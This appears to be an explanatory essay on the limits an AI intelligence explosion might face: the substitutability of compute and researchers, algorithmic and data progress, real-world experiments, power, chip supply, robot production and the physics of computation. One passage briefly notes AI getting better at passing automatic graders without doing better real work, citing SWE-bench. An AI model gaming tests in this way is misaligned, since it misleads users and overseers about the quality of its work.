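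Critics doubted that events could move as fast as *AI 2027* describes. Nathan Lambert argued in *State of play of AI progress* that AI is getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few, and that software development will still face largely the same constraints. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, questioned whether better algorithms alone could bring such rapid gains. Even Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario's 2027 date for superintelligence is too early. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

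### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed.

Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Counting raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers were strong substitutes. Counting frontier-scale experiments gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

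The answers differ because raw compute got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Since raw compute was getting cheaper, they were probably using it to replace some of their researchers' work. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

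Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements.

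There is one statistical reason to prefer the frontier version. Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

The answer depends a lot on how small an experiment can be and still predict results at full scale. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the size of a useful test and full scale stays fixed, but AIs might be better than human researchers at learning from small tests.

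### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small tests are less useful if the best algorithms look unimpressive in them. An earlier estimate found that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements, and could explain only a small part of that gain. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, all those tested raised it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

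Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models get larger. Developers replaced an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and Gundlach and colleagues project that it would reach about 350-fold at the scale of 2023 models. They estimate that the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude.

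If this is right, some of what looks like progress in algorithms really comes from growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T start out equal, doubling both quadruples C, but doubling only A leaves C unchanged, so with fixed chips, further work on algorithms would be wasted. Nobody thinks real algorithms are that extreme, but the example shows how progress could have been rapid in the past and still stop when the supply of chips stops growing.

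The 350-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. A fixed stock of chips would still be very large, so a company could keep using algorithms that need scale, but it would have trouble finding new ones.

Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting results at larger scales. In 2020 researchers published a rule for balancing model size and data that turned out to be wrong, partly because they had derived it from small models. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using tiny models, by measuring how quickly each design improved with scale. If their extrapolation is sound, automated researchers could use the same method to find the next such algorithm with little compute.

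### Delays that more chips don't remove

Some steps take time no matter how many chips a company has. If a training run takes three months and the company retrains from scratch each time, it can produce at most four generations of models a year. But it can use some of its gains in efficiency to shorten the runs. With algorithms ten times as efficient, it could train an equally good model in about nine days, a much better one in three months, or something in between. It can also improve an existing model through fine-tuning and better tools. Retraining therefore seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

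Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues more generally that work that people or AIs can't do in parallel could limit how fast research goes. Standard growth models leave out this limit and assume that research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. Similarly, many computations in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each one takes just as long unless the chips get faster. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit those results together.

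Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models still apply, and r decides whether there is an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology overall, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
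- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which of these is true. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of the same model also share its biases. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

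### How researchers could measure the bottleneck

Most of these disagreements persist because no experiment has varied compute and labour separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomising how much labour each team gets, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human staff. Such an experiment would measure σ directly, without relying on Whitfill and Wu's guesses about past prices and spending.

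For parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and letting each group work for a fixed period. At some point, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly that point moves.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This is probably the most useful test for the dispute over frontier-scale experiments, but it needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Outsiders can afford to experiment on something like NanoGPT, but they would have to assume that the results hold for models many thousands of times larger.

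## What limits would data, real-world experiments, power and physics set?

AI companies also need data to train their models. People wrote most of the web pages that models learn from, and companies pay experts to produce much of the more specialised material. If this supply runs short, AI research could slow down even if companies have plenty of compute for experiments.

### How much software progress is really better data

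Most estimates of software progress include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a misnomer.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks data accounts for much of algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic maths, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks.

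Millidge argued from experience, but he suggested a test that would train old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports roughly that test, using a public model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

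These models were tiny, trained with at most a two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Small models probably benefit more from carefully filtered data because they have less capacity for low-quality data. Many new designs are also valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a small test can't detect. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which has produced many of the recent gains.

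If better data did drive much of the progress, past trends may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. The newer datasets were mostly better selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could find this kind of improvement by training models on different data and seeing which did best.

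### Why AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer

Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. AI can write many maths problems, keep only the correct solutions, and use them to train the next model, as the news site Transformer explains in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The rules of chess also make it easy to check who has won, so DeepMind's AlphaZero was able to master the game in four hours by playing against itself.

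Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. A model that has read plenty of strategy advice for a board game, for example, can write convincing advice and still play badly. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

Reed thinks more efficient learning can't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations can't supply that data, because nobody knows how customers or voters will react until they do. AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would get better at passing tests without getting much better at real work. This happens to some extent even in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

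Tom Davidson replies to this kind of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that today's models need far too much data, but expects automated researchers to invent learning algorithms at least as efficient as a human's. AlphaZero's learning method works for both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. With a good enough learning algorithm, AI could get over 300 years of experience in each job from a thousand people recording their work for four months. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

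Davidson's argument seems stronger for AI research and Reed's for the rest of the economy. An AI company can watch its own research closely, see where its models fail and build exercises to correct those failures. A recording of a chief executive's working day shows what the executive decided, but not what would have happened if they had decided differently.

Davidson expects data to cause some delay even in AI research. Companies can now pay bankers to demonstrate how to build a financial model, but once AI is better than the bankers, it has to construct better examples itself, which takes a lot of thinking and compute. Today's models understand the Transformer thanks to millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but nothing comparable would exist for a design that AI had just invented. Purely synthetic data also often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data.

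Davidson would be surprised if all this made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He also argues that it wouldn't stop the acceleration, because it would slow every step by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting quicker still get quicker. This is only true if the proportion stays constant, and it could easily grow, for example if AI's work becomes harder to check as it gets more advanced. Davidson also accepts that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

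### Experiments in the outside world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests thinking about such limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. It may help little if something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

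He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
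- The laws of physics limit, for example, how densely engineers can pack transistors.

Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for instance by finding ways to replace experiments on live animals with test-tube ones. He expects AI to speed up the discovery of important biological tools, such as gene editing, by ten times or more. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a system found in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone repurposed it for gene editing.

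Overall, he predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He assumes millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. So even this optimistic forecast implies that slow experiments and other obstacles would keep most of the extra thinking from speeding up progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence would need far less data than people do. In a short story, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would hypothesize general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that a few frames of video can't show that masses attract each other. The apple would fall the same way inside an accelerating spaceship. The gravity between two apples is billions of times weaker than the push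 of a gentle breeze, so no ordinary video would reveal it. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a specially built balance to measure such a force.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. He may well be right that people make poor use of their data. But titotal and Amodei seem to be right that choosing between theories requires the right measurements, and that somebody has to build the instruments.

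The slow pace of cells and clinical trials limits what AI can achieve in medicine, but it doesn't slow research on AI software. Missing data can affect both, and so could safety checks if companies or governments required them. Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck is therefore much more convincing for medicine or manufacturing than for AI software. AI could become far more capable well before most of the world changed.

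### Power, chips and building time

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large training runs could get by 2030 under four possible limits. It measured size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Limit | Supply Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
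| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one company, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency here means the minimum time a training run's successive steps take. A company can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this stops helping much.

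Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, a little over 1% of average US power generation in 2023. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth in compute, data and energy could continue until 2030.

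The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though it grew faster in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts. A 6-gigawatt training run would need roughly six times as much power, from one site or several.

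Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow because bigger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. These delays add up because investors want to see results before they pay for the next expansion. If the earlier trend had continued, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with the delays it would take until about 2035.

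Chip sales haven't shown this slowdown yet, and companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI completed its original Colossus supercomputer in 122 days. Still, a software intelligence explosion that took less than a year would be over before anyone could plan and open a new chip factory, so AI companies would have to rely on the chips they already had or had ordered.

### Factories that build more factories

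AI might eventually remove this limit by automating physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more and better robots. They expect the loop to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can copy a new AI system millions of times at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

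In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It could watch them through cameras, give each one advice and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would produce about twice as much and better management would triple output. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold.

Next, robots take over from the workers. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar guess that a fully automated system could initially double in about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to reach a similar figure for the output of a fully automated economy. Robots would also become cheaper to make as production grew. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, which matches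 the US economy's record of cutting costs, then in a little under five years the number of robots would be doubling every week. By then there would be more than 100,000 times as many robots.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble objects from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could fall to days or weeks. They note that fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days.

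Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines built by AI. It accepts that automated research might quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but says that people who expect nanotechnology a year or two later have rarely worked out how hard it would be to develop. Epoch AI wants researchers to pick a specific technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long the engineering would take. Such work has sometimes succeeded. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there.

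There is more reason for caution about the first few years, because today's factories limit robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision gears for robot joints would currently limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Production can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open, so AI would have to speed up ordinary construction before it could benefit from a robot boom. If it did, the extra chips and electricity from that boom could restart an intelligence explosion that had faded for lack of compute.

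### How far better software could go

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress with no new chips at all. They start when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The result depends mainly on three numbers:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
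- The returns to software research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its limit.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The parameter p measures how much extra AIs help when they work in parallel, and its median is 0.3. The value of r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

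By Davidson and Houlden's measure, software has recently doubled every three months. At the median values, an eightfold speed-up cuts this to 11 days. Each of the next few doublings is up to 3% shorter than the last, but after eight doublings r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. The first year still contains about 26 doublings, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden count this as a little over three years of AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute.

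After running the simulation with many combinations of values, they put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much faith in the exact numbers.

Davidson and Houlden set the substitution parameter, ρ, at 0, so their model has no top speed. With the ρ estimated for US manufacturing, even the median initial speed-up would be impossible. A data handicap that grew by only 4% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration in the median case, although research would still be about eight times as fast as before.

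They are least certain about how far away the limit is. They assume that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of learning, which suggests that AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the limit is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude away.

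Improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AIs, add an estimated 4 to 10 more orders of magnitude. The largest gain, up to 5 orders of magnitude, comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule, which relates the best size for a language model to the amount of training data. By this rule, the brain has far too many connections for the little data it sees in a lifetime, and a much smaller brain could learn as much from more data.

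James Tillman, a colleague of Davidson's, doubts this item. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The rule was not tested on anything close to that. Leaving the item out would reduce Davidson and Houlden's raw total for improvements on human learning from 4–14 orders of magnitude to 3–9 (they had already cut the 14 to 10 to avoid double counting). There would still be a lot of room for progress, but ten years of progress in one year would be less likely, because it depends on the limit being far away.

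### The minimum energy of computation

Physics also limits how efficient the chips themselves can become. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At about room temperature (300 kelvin), this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation erases more than one bit. If we assume each erases roughly a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

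The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to close a 240,000-fold efficiency gap. Engineers will probably run into other problems first, such as the energy needed to move data around a chip. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it is 35 times as efficient as an H100 chip.
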